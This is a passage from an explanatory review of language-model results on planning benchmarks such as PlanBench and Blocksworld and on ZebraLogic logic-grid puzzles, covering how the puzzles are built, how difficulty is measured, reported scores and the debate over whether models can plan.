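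The comparison with planners also needs caution because Bohnet and colleagues gave the planners only 60 seconds per problem, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. LAMA failed on High Towers problems once there were about 600 blocks. That many blocks can be stacked one on another in roughly 360,000 ways, and planners of this type usually list the possible actions before they start searching. A failure after one minute may therefore reflect the size of the list more than the difficulty of the search. An optimal planner, A* with the LM-Cut heuristic, solved only the smallest High Towers problem.

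Giving the classical planners more time would probably narrow the gap in Blocksworld but not close it. With 30 minutes per task, LAMA solved 28 of Corrêa and colleagues' 45 Blocksworld tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 29, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 35. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a study of robot planning, used a limit of 300 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all 48 of the study's Blocksworld problems, in about 102 seconds each, while Fast Downward solved 13. But the researchers chose the problems to strain classical planners, so they aren't a fair sample of planning problems either.

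Neither study shows that language models outperform classical planners at finding shortest plans in general. Corrêa and colleagues did not test optimal planning, but write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in it. When an optimal planner finishes, it has also proved that no shorter plan exists. The researchers knew that Gemini's plans were optimal only because they had a formula.

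### Recent scores on PlanBench and other planning tests

The 600 standard Blocksworld problems no longer distinguish the best models. *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 solved 99.1% of Blocksworld problems without help. These are almost certainly the same 600 problems, because the scores in the same table for GPT-4o (35.5%) and Claude 3.5 (54.8%) exactly match those that Valmeekam and colleagues published for the 600 problems in 2024.

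*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's smaller, faster models, on 50 problems from each of four PlanBench domains, which did not include ordinary Blocksworld. Working alone, the model averaged 99.2% in Depots and 96.8% in Logistics over three runs, and scored about 97% in the two obfuscated domains. These are the highest PlanBench scores for a model released since 2025.

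OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did far worse in the same study, with 21.3% in Depots and 49.3% in Logistics. It averaged about 28% over the four domains, compared with 76.6% for the older and smaller GPT-5-mini. The settings or the marking are more likely to explain this gap than weaker planning, particularly as GPT-5.2 had solved all 48 difficult Blocksworld problems in *SafeGen-LLM*.

The marking was less reliable than PlanBench's own. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether each plan, written in English, corresponded to the reference plan, instead of checking the plans with a validator. When they repeated the judging three times on the same GPT-5.4 answers, the score varied by 6 percentage points in Depots and 10 in Logistics. This variation is too small to explain GPT-5.4's low scores, but it makes small differences between models meaningless.

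A tight limit on output can also lower a score. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, report that their language model solved 67.5% of ordinary Blocksworld problems, none of which needed more than 12 steps. They capped each answer at 2,048 tokens. On ZebraLogic, o1-preview used more than twice that many tokens per puzzle on average, so a reasoning model might reach this cap before finishing a plan.

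Planning tests with less standard rules remain difficult. *PlanningBench* (2026), which is unrelated to PlanBench, marks each plan against a checklist of requirements. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, met 92.35% of the requirements on average but met all of them on only 63.17% of problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro met all of them on 53.25%. One missed requirement can make a plan useless, so the percentages of problems with every requirement met better indicate whether someone could carry out the plans.

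*MindTopo* (2026) tests reasoning about topological properties of space, such as connection and enclosure. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, averaged 49.80% on the planning tasks, the highest score of any model tested on the full set. On the easy level, it scored 81.87%, while people scored 99.87%. High scores in Blocksworld and Logistics therefore don't carry over to every task that requires planning.

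### Cost and guarantees

A classical planner guarantees soundness, meaning that every plan it returns is valid, and completeness, meaning that it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. A language model guarantees neither, so it can confidently return an invalid plan or fail to find a plan when one exists.

A validator largely solves the first problem. Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, so a user can run VAL on every answer and discard the invalid ones. The user still has no plan when the model fails, but the validator's error messages can help the model try again. Valmeekam and colleagues call this arrangement LLM-Modulo. In earlier tests it solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems and 70% of Logistics problems. A similar loop in *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* raised GPT-4o's Blocksworld score from 35.5% to 69.5%. DeepSeek-R1 could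 gain at most 0.9 points because it already scored 99.1%.

Another option is to let the model write the PDDL and leave the search to a planner. La Malfa and colleagues' system works this way and also repairs errors in the PDDL. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 21.3% to 90.0% in Depots and from 49.3% to 100% in Logistics. Gemini 3 Flash was already close to 100% and gained almost nothing. The planner guarantees only that the plan is correct for the PDDL it receives, so if the model has misunderstood the user's request, the plan will solve a different problem from the one the user meant.

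Completeness matters less in practice than in theory, because planners run out of time and memory. Scorpion Maidu failed to solve 126 of the 360 competition tasks in 30 minutes each. A language model may find a plan for such a task, and a validator can then confirm that it works. The planner is still better for showing that no plan exists, for example that an attacker can't reach a protected computer, because a language model's statement that it found no plan proves very little.

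Language models also still need far more computing resources than classical planners. The planners in Corrêa and colleagues' study each used one processor core and typically solved a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. The researchers conclude that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time, even where they solve as many tasks. A classical planner is usually the better choice for a company that plans thousands of similar deliveries a day, but a language model makes more sense for a one-off problem that nobody has written in PDDL.

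### The claim that language models cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and one of PlanBench's creators, has long argued that language models cannot plan. He calls them "n-gram models on steroids" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). An n-gram model predicts the next word from the few words before it. On this view, a language model is a huge but unreliable memory, like the fast, intuitive thinking psychologists call System 1. Planning needs slow, deliberate thinking, known as System 2, because an early action can block a later one. Kambhampati sees nothing in the training of language models that would produce System 2 thinking.

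A model might still write correct plans by recalling similar ones from its training data. In a post for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati compares this to a job candidate memorising the question bank for an interview. Obfuscation was meant to expose such recall. The strongest evidence for it was GPT-4's collapse on the renamed problems, along with the low scores on ordinary Blocksworld.

Kambhampati sees a role for language models in planning. In the LLM-Modulo framework, they propose plans and a separate program checks the plans.

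When o1-preview appeared, Kambhampati and his co-authors on the 2024 study narrowed the claim. They still called ordinary language models approximate retrievers, but they called o1 an approximate reasoner and guessed that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it which chains of reasoning were useful. They continued to object to its failures on larger and unsolvable problems, its cost and its lack of guarantees. In 2025, PPC Land's *Large language models lack true reasoning capabilities researchers argue* reported that Kambhampati still described what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". According to Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, he has also argued that the "reasoning traces" of reasoning models, the intermediate steps they write out, amount to less than they seem to.

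The newer results refute the claim as a description of what models can do. One system solved 245 of 360 new competition tasks without tools, and a validator checked every step, so the system can produce plans. It cannot have copied them, because the tasks were new and some of the plans had more than 200 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved almost as many of the tasks when random strings replaced all the names, so the argument from obfuscation is now much weaker for the best models.

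A weaker form of Kambhampati's explanation is harder to rule out. A model could recall a general procedure, such as moving every block to the table and rebuilding, and then apply it carefully to a new problem. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the optimal plan, however long the plan was. They take this as evidence that the model works through the problem one step at a time. Kambhampati's doubts about reasoning traces don't undermine this finding, because it doesn't depend on the written reasoning being a faithful account. But a model following a fixed procedure would also be expected to use a constant number of tokens per step, while a search among many alternatives would normally need more tokens per step as problems grew.

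Whether following a recipe counts as planning depends partly on the definition. Most people would say that someone who rebuilds a 50-block tower this way has planned, in the everyday sense. Researchers in automated planning tend to require a method that also works in a domain with no known recipe. Good results in eight different domains are some evidence that models have such a method, but the weak results in Rovers and Sokoban are a reason not to overstate it.

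Some researchers still defend the older view. In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel and colleagues (2026) tested the component skills of planning and found that, with a few exceptions, models scored below 65%. They conclude that even reasoning models can't reliably identify which actions are possible in a given state. Models can still score highly on whole plans, because a solver needs to find only one useful legal action at each step, not every legal action.

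In October 2026, Debnath and colleagues still described language models as unreliable planners, citing a report that leading models solve fewer than 3% of standard PDDL problems. That figure is out of date for the best models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68% on Corrêa and colleagues' tasks.

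## How does ZebraLogic build puzzles and measure their difficulty?

Like PlanBench, ZebraLogic tests passive reasoning, but its puzzles involve no actions or changing states. The model fills in one grid from a list of clues. Lin and colleagues measure each puzzle's difficulty both by counting the possible grids and by running a solver on the clues.

### Logic grid puzzles as constraint problems

ZebraLogic uses logic grid puzzles, often called zebra puzzles after a famous one that asks who owns the zebra. Each puzzle has *N* houses, numbered from left to right, and *M* attributes, such as name, drink and hobby. Each attribute has *N* values, one for each house. Only one assignment of values to houses fits all the clues.

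Such a puzzle is a constraint satisfaction problem, which means that the solver has to give values to variables so that every stated condition holds. Each cell of the grid is a variable. Lin and colleagues write *x*<sub>*a*,*k*</sub> for the value of attribute *a* in house *k*, *H* for the set of houses and *V*<sub>*a*</sub> for the possible values of *a*. The rule that each value appears exactly once is then

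{*x*<sub>*a*,*k*</sub> | *k* ∈ *H*} = *V*<sub>*a*</sub>  for every attribute *a*

The clues add further conditions. "Arnold is not in the first house" becomes *x*<sub>Name,1</sub> ≠ Arnold. "The person who likes milk is Eric" means that, for every house *k*, *x*<sub>Name,*k*</sub> is Eric if and only if *x*<sub>Drink,*k*</sub> is milk.

The table lists the clue types. Its last column shows how much each type narrows the options in a four-house puzzle, where two values from different attributes have 4 × 4 = 16 possible pairs of positions.

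| Clue type | Example | Positions still possible with four houses |
|---|---|---|
| Found at | The tea drinker lives in house 3 | 1 of 4 (one value only) |
| Same house | The musician drinks tea | 4 of 16 |
| Not at | The musician does not drink tea | 12 of 16 |
| Directly left or right | The green house is directly to the left of the white house | 3 of 16 |
| Side by side | The musician and the tea drinker are neighbours | 6 of 16 |
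| Left or right of | The coffee drinker lives somewhere to the left of the tea drinker | 6 of 16 |
| One or two between | There is one house between the coffee drinker and the tea drinker | 4 of 16 |

### A puzzle solved clue by clue

Lin and colleagues illustrate the format with a puzzle that has three houses and three attributes. The names are Eric, Peter and Arnold, the drinks are milk, water and tea, and the hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. In shortened form, the six clues are:

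1. Arnold does not live in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer does not live in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker does not live in house 2.

Before the solver applies any clues, there are 216 possible grids. The table shows how many remain after each clue, with the clues in a convenient order.

| Clue | What follows | Grids left |
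|---|---|---|
| 4 | Someone lives to the left of the milk drinker, so milk is in house 2 or 3 | 48 |
| 6 | Milk is in house 3, so cooking is in house 2 | 24 |
| 2 | Eric lives in house 3 | 8 |
| 3 | Photography is not in house 1, and cooking has taken house 2, so photography is in house 3 and gardening in house 1 | 4 |
| 1 | Arnold is not in house 1, and Eric has taken house 3, so Arnold lives in house 2 and Peter in house 1 | 2 |
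| 5 | Arnold drinks water, which leaves tea for Peter | 1 |

Peter therefore lives in house 1, drinks tea and likes gardening. Arnold lives in house 2, drinks water and likes cooking. Eric lives in house 3, drinks milk and likes photography.

Every step follows from the ones before it, so the solver never has to guess. The solver does need to know that the row has ends, which no clue states. The paper's formula for clue 4 covers only houses 1 and 2, so by itself it would allow the cook to live in house 3. Lin and colleagues exclude this with a separate rule that the last house is not to the left of any other.

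### Assuming something and taking it back

Other puzzles are easier to solve by trying a possibility and seeing whether it fails. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a short example in one of its prompts. Three houses are red, green and blue, and their residents drink tea, coffee and milk. The red house is house 1, the tea drinker lives in the green house, and the coffee drinker lives directly to the right of the milk drinker.

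The green house must be house 2 or house 3. If it were house 2, tea would be there, leaving houses 1 and 3 for milk and coffee. But milk and coffee must be in neighbouring houses, so the green house is house 3. Tea is therefore in house 3, milk is in house 1 and coffee is in house 2, which is blue.

A more observant solver could avoid this backtracking. Milk and coffee are next to each other, so tea must be at one end of the row, and it can't be in house 1 because that house is red. The amount of backtracking a puzzle needs therefore depends partly on the solver.

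Lin and colleagues call this kind of solving non-monotonic reasoning. Logicians normally use that term for drawing provisional conclusions that new information can overturn. These puzzles provide all their information at the start, and dropping a failed assumption is an ordinary proof by contradiction. The abstract of the published conference version has the phrase "complex deductive tasks" instead.

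### How the generator works

The generator starts with the solution, picking *M* attributes from a list of 25, always including the name, and filling the grid at random. It then lists every true clue about that grid that its sentence templates can express. Far fewer clues are needed to determine the grid, so the generator removes them one at a time. After each removal, a solver checks whether the remaining clues still allow only the original grid. If they don't, the generator puts the clue back.

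In the worked puzzle, for example, the generator could not have removed clue 6. Without it, milk could also be in house 2, and three grids would fit. Removing any of the other five clues also leaves more than one solution.

When the generator removes clues, it is more likely to pick simple types, such as "found at", than "not at" clues. This tends to leave the less direct clues in the puzzle. None of the six clues in the worked example directly states which house anyone lives in.

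The paper's pseudocode does not match its text. According to the text, the generator keeps removing clues until no more can go, but the pseudocode has a "break" command immediately after the first successful removal, so a program that followed it would remove one clue and stop. The published puzzles fit the text, with an average of 10.4 clues. The average grid has 16 cells, and each cell provides one true "found at" clue, so removing only one clue would leave an average of at least 15.

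Deleting the "break" would not be enough to correct the pseudocode, because the loop would then run forever. Its only other stopping condition is an empty list of clues, which it can never reach because no puzzle has a unique solution without clues. A working program has to stop once it has tried every clue. The "break" would make sense in a generator that starts again from the first clue after each successful removal, like the one in *The Bicameral Model* (2026), a study of paired language models. The printed version may be missing an outer loop.

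The resulting set of clues is minimal, but not always the smallest possible. Five other clues would also produce the grid in the worked example: the tea drinker is directly left of the cook, the cook is directly left of the milk drinker, the gardener is directly left of Arnold, Arnold is directly left of the photographer, and Eric is not in the first house. The generator can miss such a set because it never swaps one clue for another.

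The generator in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) works in the opposite direction, adding true clues until only one solution remains and then deleting any that are no longer needed.

The templates keep the language simple, but some words can still be ambiguous. For example, "cat" could belong to either of two ZebraLogic attributes, "Animal" and "Pet". In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model label every value with its attribute before it translates the puzzles for a solver.

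### Search space and Z3 conflicts

The first measure of difficulty is the search space, the number of candidate grids before the solver applies any clues. The *N* values of one attribute can go into *N* houses in *N*! = *N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1 ways. With *M* attributes, the search space is

(*N*!)<sup>*M*</sup>

The worked puzzle has (3!)<sup>3</sup> = 6<sup>3</sup> = 216 candidates. A puzzle with three houses and four attributes has 6<sup>4</sup> = 1,296, and one with four houses and three attributes has 24<sup>3</sup> = 13,824. Both have 12 cells, but adding a house enlarges the search space much more than adding an attribute.

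This number is easy to calculate, but it grows faster than the work of solving the puzzle, because a single clue can exclude most of the candidates. In a 2024 post introducing the benchmark, one of its creators reported taking about a minute and a half for a puzzle with three houses and three attributes, and 10 to 15 minutes for one with four of each. The search space grew about 1,500-fold, while the solving time grew seven- to tenfold. These are one person's informal timings, but the difference is large.

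The second measure depends on the clues as well as the size of the grid. Z3 is a general-purpose solver that can treat a puzzle as a set of true-or-false statements, such as "Eric lives in house 3". In *Automatic Solutions of Logic Puzzles*, Sempolinski (2009) explains unit propagation, the basic step that solvers like Z3 use. Suppose A is false, at least one of A, B and C is true, and B can be true only if A is. Then B must be false, so C must be true. Each new fact may settle another statement, and sometimes this chain solves the whole puzzle.

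If the chain stops before the puzzle is solved, the solver assumes a value for one of the open statements and continues. When this leads to a contradiction, Z3 counts a conflict, records a rule that excludes the combination responsible, and backtracks. Lin and colleagues run Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and average the number of conflicts. Averaging makes sense because the count from a single run depends partly on luck. In the puzzle with the coloured houses, a solver that first assumed green was in house 2 would hit a contradiction, while one that started with house 3 would not. According to Lin and colleagues, simple forward deduction is usually enough to solve puzzles with no conflicts.

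The two measures can disagree because the search space ignores the clues. Even the largest grid would need no search if the clues named the house for every value. *SMTrap* (2026), a study of puzzles that make reasoning models waste computing time, replaced 7 of the 60 clues in a puzzle larger than any in ZebraLogic. The old clues gave exact positions, such as "The Beer drinker lives in House 7", and the new ones included "The Tea drinker is next to the Curry person". The grid was the same, so the average search space did not change, but Z3's conflicts rose from 290 to 5,720.

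Jeon and colleagues used the same difference to build ZebraLogic-Hard, a set of 500 new puzzles. These puzzles have search spaces broadly similar to those in the original benchmark but much higher conflict counts. Two puzzles in the same size group can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

Conflict counts are also limited because they measure difficulty for Z3, and another solver or another way of translating the clues could rank the puzzles differently. Some evidence suggests that the counts are relevant to language models too, as o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts.

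*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* measures difficulty as the smallest number of clues that together refute a false claim about the grid. This number does not depend on the steps a solver takes. In the worked puzzle, clue 4 alone refutes the claim that the milk drinker lives in house 1, while refuting the claim that Arnold lives in house 3 takes three clues, such as 2, 4 and 6. The measure applies to a single question about a puzzle, whereas ZebraLogic asks for the whole grid.

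### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Lin and colleagues also describe the ZebraLogic problem as NP-complete, citing Sempolinski. He proves that a proposed solution is quick to check, because checking only requires comparing the grid with each clue. He also proves that deciding whether a puzzle has a solution is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

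For the second part, Sempolinski uses Latin squares, which are *n* × *n* grids with each number from 1 to *n* once in every row and column. Charles Colbourn had already proved that deciding whether a partly filled Latin square can be completed is NP-complete. Sempolinski turns each partly filled square into a logic puzzle. In ZebraLogic's terms, each row becomes a house, each number becomes an attribute, and the attribute's value is the column where the number appears in that row. A 3 in row 2, column 4 becomes a "found at" clue, and "not at" clues prevent two numbers from sharing a cell. A fast method for solving every logic puzzle would therefore also quickly determine whether any partly filled Latin square can be completed.

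Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, the time needed for the hardest puzzles grows faster than any fixed power of their size. But this is about the hardest puzzles as size grows without limit, and ZebraLogic's largest grids have 36 cells. Sempolinski found that simple solvers handled most of his test puzzles efficiently. ZebraLogic's generator also relies on solving puzzles quickly, since it checks for a unique solution each time it tries to remove a clue.

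Lin and colleagues infer from the theorem that the number of reasoning tokens a model needs may grow exponentially with puzzle size. That is possible, but the theorem doesn't establish it for randomly generated puzzles. The theorem also concerns whether a solution exists, whereas every ZebraLogic puzzle is guaranteed to have exactly one.

### The 1,000 puzzles

The benchmark has 40 puzzles for each of 25 sizes, from two to six houses and from two to six attributes. Lin and colleagues divide the sizes into four groups by search space.| Group | Search space | Sizes | Puzzles |
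|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Under 10<sup>3</sup> | 2 houses with 2 to 6 attributes; 3 houses with 2 or 3; 4 houses with 2 | 320 |
| Medium | 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> | 3 houses with 4 to 6 attributes; 4 houses with 3 or 4; 5 or 6 houses with 2 | 280 |
| Large | 10<sup>6</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> | 4 houses with 5 or 6 attributes; 5 houses with 3 or 4; 6 houses with 3 | 200 |
| X-Large | 10<sup>10</sup> or more | 5 houses with 5 or 6 attributes; 6 houses with 4 to 6 | 200 |

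The overall score depends on this mixture, so a model that solved every Small puzzle and nothing else would score 32%. The X-Large group is broad, since a puzzle with six houses and six attributes (6×6) has more than five million times as many candidate solutions as a 5×5 one. Skaisgiris and colleagues extended the range with ZebraExtreme, a set of 400 puzzles with up to eight houses and ten attributes.

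### Answers and marking

The solved example in the prompt has three houses and two attributes. The new puzzle follows, with a blank template in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. The template has a field for the model's reasoning and one for each cell of the solution. The marking program checks only the solution, so a correct grid gets full credit even if the model's explanation is wrong.

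Puzzle-level accuracy, the main score, is the share of puzzles in which every cell is correct. Cell-level accuracy is the share of cells filled correctly. If a model solved the worked puzzle but swapped tea and water, it would get seven of nine cells right and still fail the puzzle. Cell-level accuracy makes weak models look better than they are, because even a random grid that used each value once would get one cell in *N* right on average, which is half the cells in a two-house puzzle.

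Cell-level accuracy can also be lower than puzzle-level accuracy. Lin and colleagues report that o1, OpenAI's successor to o1-preview, solved 81.0% of puzzles but filled 78.7% of cells correctly. This is probably because they pooled the cells of all the puzzles, so a failed 6×6 grid counted nine times as much as a solved 2×2 grid.

EvalScope's *ZebraLogicBench*, a ready-made version of the test, reports both kinds of accuracy and counts missing answers separately. EvalScope labels the default set-up "zero-shot", although the prompt includes the solved example that Lin and colleagues used.

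The puzzles are public, and the solutions are only partly protected. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which helped create the benchmark, published one version without answers and another with them. On its *Zebra Logic Bench* page, Ai2 asks people to apply for the second version, to keep the answers from leaking into training data. In practice, users have to log in and accept the conditions, including sharing their contact details. EvalScope's public documentation also includes the complete solution to one five-house puzzle.

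Hiding the answers makes developers less likely to collect them by accident. But it offers little protection against anyone who wants them, because each puzzle has only one solution and an ordinary solver can find it from the published clues.

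## Does accuracy still fall as ZebraLogic puzzles grow?

Puzzle size now seems to make little difference to the best models' accuracy within ZebraLogic's range. In early 2025, accuracy fell steeply as puzzles grew. OpenAI's o1 solved 97.2% of the Small puzzles but only 42.5% of the X-Large ones. The highest score a developer has since reported for the whole set is 97.3%, which leaves little room for such a drop. Smaller models still fail on most of the largest puzzles, and the few smaller models that researchers have tested on even larger puzzles solved almost none.

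### The results of early 2025

Lin and colleagues tested reasoning models and ordinary language models on all 1,000 puzzles. The table shows puzzle-level accuracy in percent. For o1, it gives the best of three runs.

| Model | Reasoning model | Overall | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
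| o1-preview | Yes | 71.4 | 98.1 | 88.2 | 59.5 | 17.0 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 59.7 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 39.0 | 12.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | No | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | No | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 24.9 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 12.8 | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The overall score is a mean weighted by the size of each group. For o1, the calculation is

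(320 × 97.2 + 280 × 92.1 + 200 × 78.0 + 200 × 42.5) / 1,000 = 81.0

o1 solved 810 puzzles in total, with 311, 258, 156 and 85 in the four size groups, from smallest to largest. A plain average of its percentages in the four groups would be lower, at 77.5%, so weighting by the number of puzzles in each group helps models that are better at small puzzles. Llama-3.1-405B solved 326 puzzles, and 260 of them were Small.

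DeepSeek-R1, the second-best model, finished only 2.3 points behind o1 overall. It solved 14 more of the Small and Medium puzzles than o1, but 37 fewer of the Large and X-Large ones.

Lin and colleagues call the decline the "curse of complexity". Most models struggled once a puzzle had more than about 10<sup>7</sup> possible grids, roughly the size of a puzzle with four houses and five attributes, or once Z3 ran into more than 20 conflicts. Making a model bigger did not solve the problem. Llama-3.1-405B has about 50 times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B and did far better on Small and Medium puzzles, but it solved only three of the 200 Large puzzles and none of the X-Large ones.

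### More attempts and second looks

Lin and colleagues also gave GPT-4o more computation per puzzle without retraining it. They sampled up to 128 answers for each puzzle and compared several ways of choosing one. In a separate experiment, they asked the model to check its own answer.

| Method | Overall | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
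| An oracle picks from 32 answers | 60.3 | 98.4 | 81.1 | 28.0 | 2.5 |
| An oracle picks from 128 answers | 69.1 | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 |
| Majority vote over 32 answers | 38.0 | 84.1 | 34.3 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Majority vote over 128 answers | 37.6 | 84.7 | 32.1 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| A reward model picks from 32 answers | 33.9 | 77.8 | 28.9 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| One self-check | 33.0 | 82.2 | 22.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
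| Two self-checks | 32.1 | 80.0 | 21.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

The oracle checks each answer against the stored solution, so a puzzle counts as solved if any of the answers is correct. With 128 answers, GPT-4o came close to o1-preview's 71.4%. That score is an upper bound on what better selection could achieve. Oracle selection is less artificial for logic puzzles than for most tests, because only one grid fits all the clues and a program that could read the clues could recognise the right answer, although it could also solve the puzzle without GPT-4o.

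GPT-4o left most X-Large puzzles unsolved even after 128 attempts at each. Its results on Large puzzles show that bad luck doesn't fully explain the failures. If it had a 2.5% chance of solving each Large puzzle on every attempt, it would solve about 96% of them at least once in 128 independent attempts. It solved only 49%, so its chance on many of the others must have been close to zero.

Without an oracle, most of the gain disappeared. For the majority vote, a program counted how often each value appeared in each cell across all the answers, then chose the answer whose cells had the highest total. This raised the score to about 38%, and going from 32 to 128 answers brought no further improvement. The reward model, a separate model trained to rate answers, did worse than the vote. Lin and colleagues note that it was designed mainly for chat and general instructions. At least one of 32 answers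 was correct for 60.3% of the puzzles, so GPT-4o often found the right grid but didn't produce it consistently enough for the vote to select it.

Self-checking helped even less. One check raised GPT-4o's score from 31.7% to 33.0%, but a second lowered it to 32.1%. When the tester told the model whether its answer was right, the score reached 34.8%, so GPT-4o corrected only 31 of its 683 wrong answers.

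### Longer reasoning

Long chains of reasoning helped much more. o1-preview wrote about ten times as many reasoning tokens as GPT-4o and solved more than twice as many puzzles. Its token count also rose with difficulty, at roughly 400 tokens per Z3 conflict on the easier puzzles.

This relationship levelled off above about 30 conflicts. Lin and colleagues suggest that o1-preview may have reached the most reasoning it could do at its size. A limit set by OpenAI could also explain the plateau. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected such a limit when o1-preview failed on long Blocksworld plans. The model usually wrote more tokens on puzzles it got wrong than on those it got right, so unusually short attempts do not explain its failures.

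OpenAI hides o1-preview's reasoning, but researchers can read the reasoning of downloadable models. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. A language model labelled each reasoning step, and a program arranged the steps in a tree, with a new branch for each assumption. When Qwen3-8B failed on ZebraLogic, it was typically because it used up its 8,192 tokens, whereas when it failed on PlanBench, it typically finished with a wrong plan.

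In one puzzle, Qwen3-8B split the problem into two cases at step 66. At step 86 it dropped the second case, although that case could still have led to the solution. It then repeated a deduction it had already made at step 68, and at step 90 it contradicted the assumption behind the first case. It did not rule out the first case and move on until step 112.

Across ZebraLogic, PlanBench and an arithmetic game, Qwen3-8B used only about 1% of its tokens to derive the same results again. After abandoning a case that could still work, it typically used about 21% of its tokens elsewhere before returning to that case. Deciding better when to give up on an assumption would therefore probably save more tokens than removing repeated steps.

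### Scores since early 2025

The 31 January 2025 version of OpenAI's o3-mini soon weakened the case for a fixed limit. According to Skaisgiris and colleagues, its score of 91.7% at the highest reasoning setting still led the official ZebraLogic leaderboard in June 2026. Even if o3-mini solved all 800 smaller puzzles, that score means it solved at least 117 of the 200 puzzles in the hardest group, X-Large, or 58.5%, compared with 42.5% for o1.

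The leaderboard seems to cover few recent models, since such an old one was still in first place. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed higher scores in May 2026. The table shows its top three scores and the lowest X-Large accuracy consistent with each.

| Model | Developer | Overall score | Minimum for X-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 97.3% | 86.5% |
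| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | Meituan | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 | Alibaba | 95.0% | 75.0% |

If these scores are right, the gap between Small and X-Large puzzles is at most 13.5 points for the top model, compared with almost 55 points for o1. The third model is notable because it is Alibaba's "instruct" version, which the company publishes separately from its "thinking" version, and the best ordinary language model in Lin and colleagues' study scored 36.2%.

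These scores are less well supported than the 2025 results. The minimums assume that the developers measured puzzle-level accuracy on the standard 1,000 puzzles. LLM Stats lists all eight of its ZebraLogic scores as self-reported and none as verified. The origin of the 97.3% is particularly unclear, because *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) does not include ZebraLogic in its comparisons. The closest benchmark in the report is LiveBench, which includes zebra puzzles among other tasks, and the same model scored 79.6% on it. The other two scores make a result above 90% plausible, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

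Skaisgiris and colleagues give a full breakdown by puzzle size for smaller models. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 66.1% of puzzles, twice as many as Llama-3.1-405B, which has about a hundred times as many parameters. Its accuracy still fell sharply as puzzles grew, from 97.8% on Small puzzles to 48% on Large and 6% on X-Large. The limit of 4,096 output tokens may explain part of that fall. The reasoning version of the same model solved only 27.5% of puzzles overall and no Large or X-Large ones. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning distracted it, but the token limit is a more likely explanation, since o1-preview averaged more than 5,000 reasoning tokens per puzzle.

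Different training can also improve a small model without making it larger. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Z3 to check reasoning steps during training. A step earned a reward if it followed from the clues and added something earlier steps did not imply. Contradictions brought a penalty. In the worked puzzle with Eric, Peter and Arnold, for example, the model would earn a reward for working out that milk belongs in house 3, but not for repeating it later. The method raised puzzle-level accuracy on ZebraLogic by up to 49.7 points over the untrained model, and by up to 15.4 points over the best training method that rewarded only the final answer.

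Training on other kinds of logic problem can also help. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), reinforcement learning on artificial logic problems raised Qwen3-4B's score from 64.7% to 75.1% on 500 multiple-choice ZebraLogic puzzles. Random rewards and rewards only for correct formatting did not improve the score, so the gain seems to depend on learning to reach correct answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data, which trains a model to imitate example answers, cut the score to 4.1%.

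### A limit of principle or of the models?

Lin and colleagues wrote that the decline suggested "inherent constraints in current LLM reasoning capabilities". But they also attributed it to too little computation while the model was answering, and they recommended training models to reason step by step, as the developers of o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had done. Later results fit this second explanation better. On the same basic task, with the same prompt format, models went from solving almost no X-Large grids to reportedly solving most of them, and better training let a 4-billion-parameter model outperform one a hundred times larger.

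Any solver with a fixed budget will eventually lose accuracy if puzzles keep getting harder. Language models have a finite number of tokens to work with, and a conventional solver such as Z3 runs out of time if a puzzle is difficult enough. The 2025 results showed where accuracy began to fall for the models of the time, but they did not establish a size that no language model could handle.

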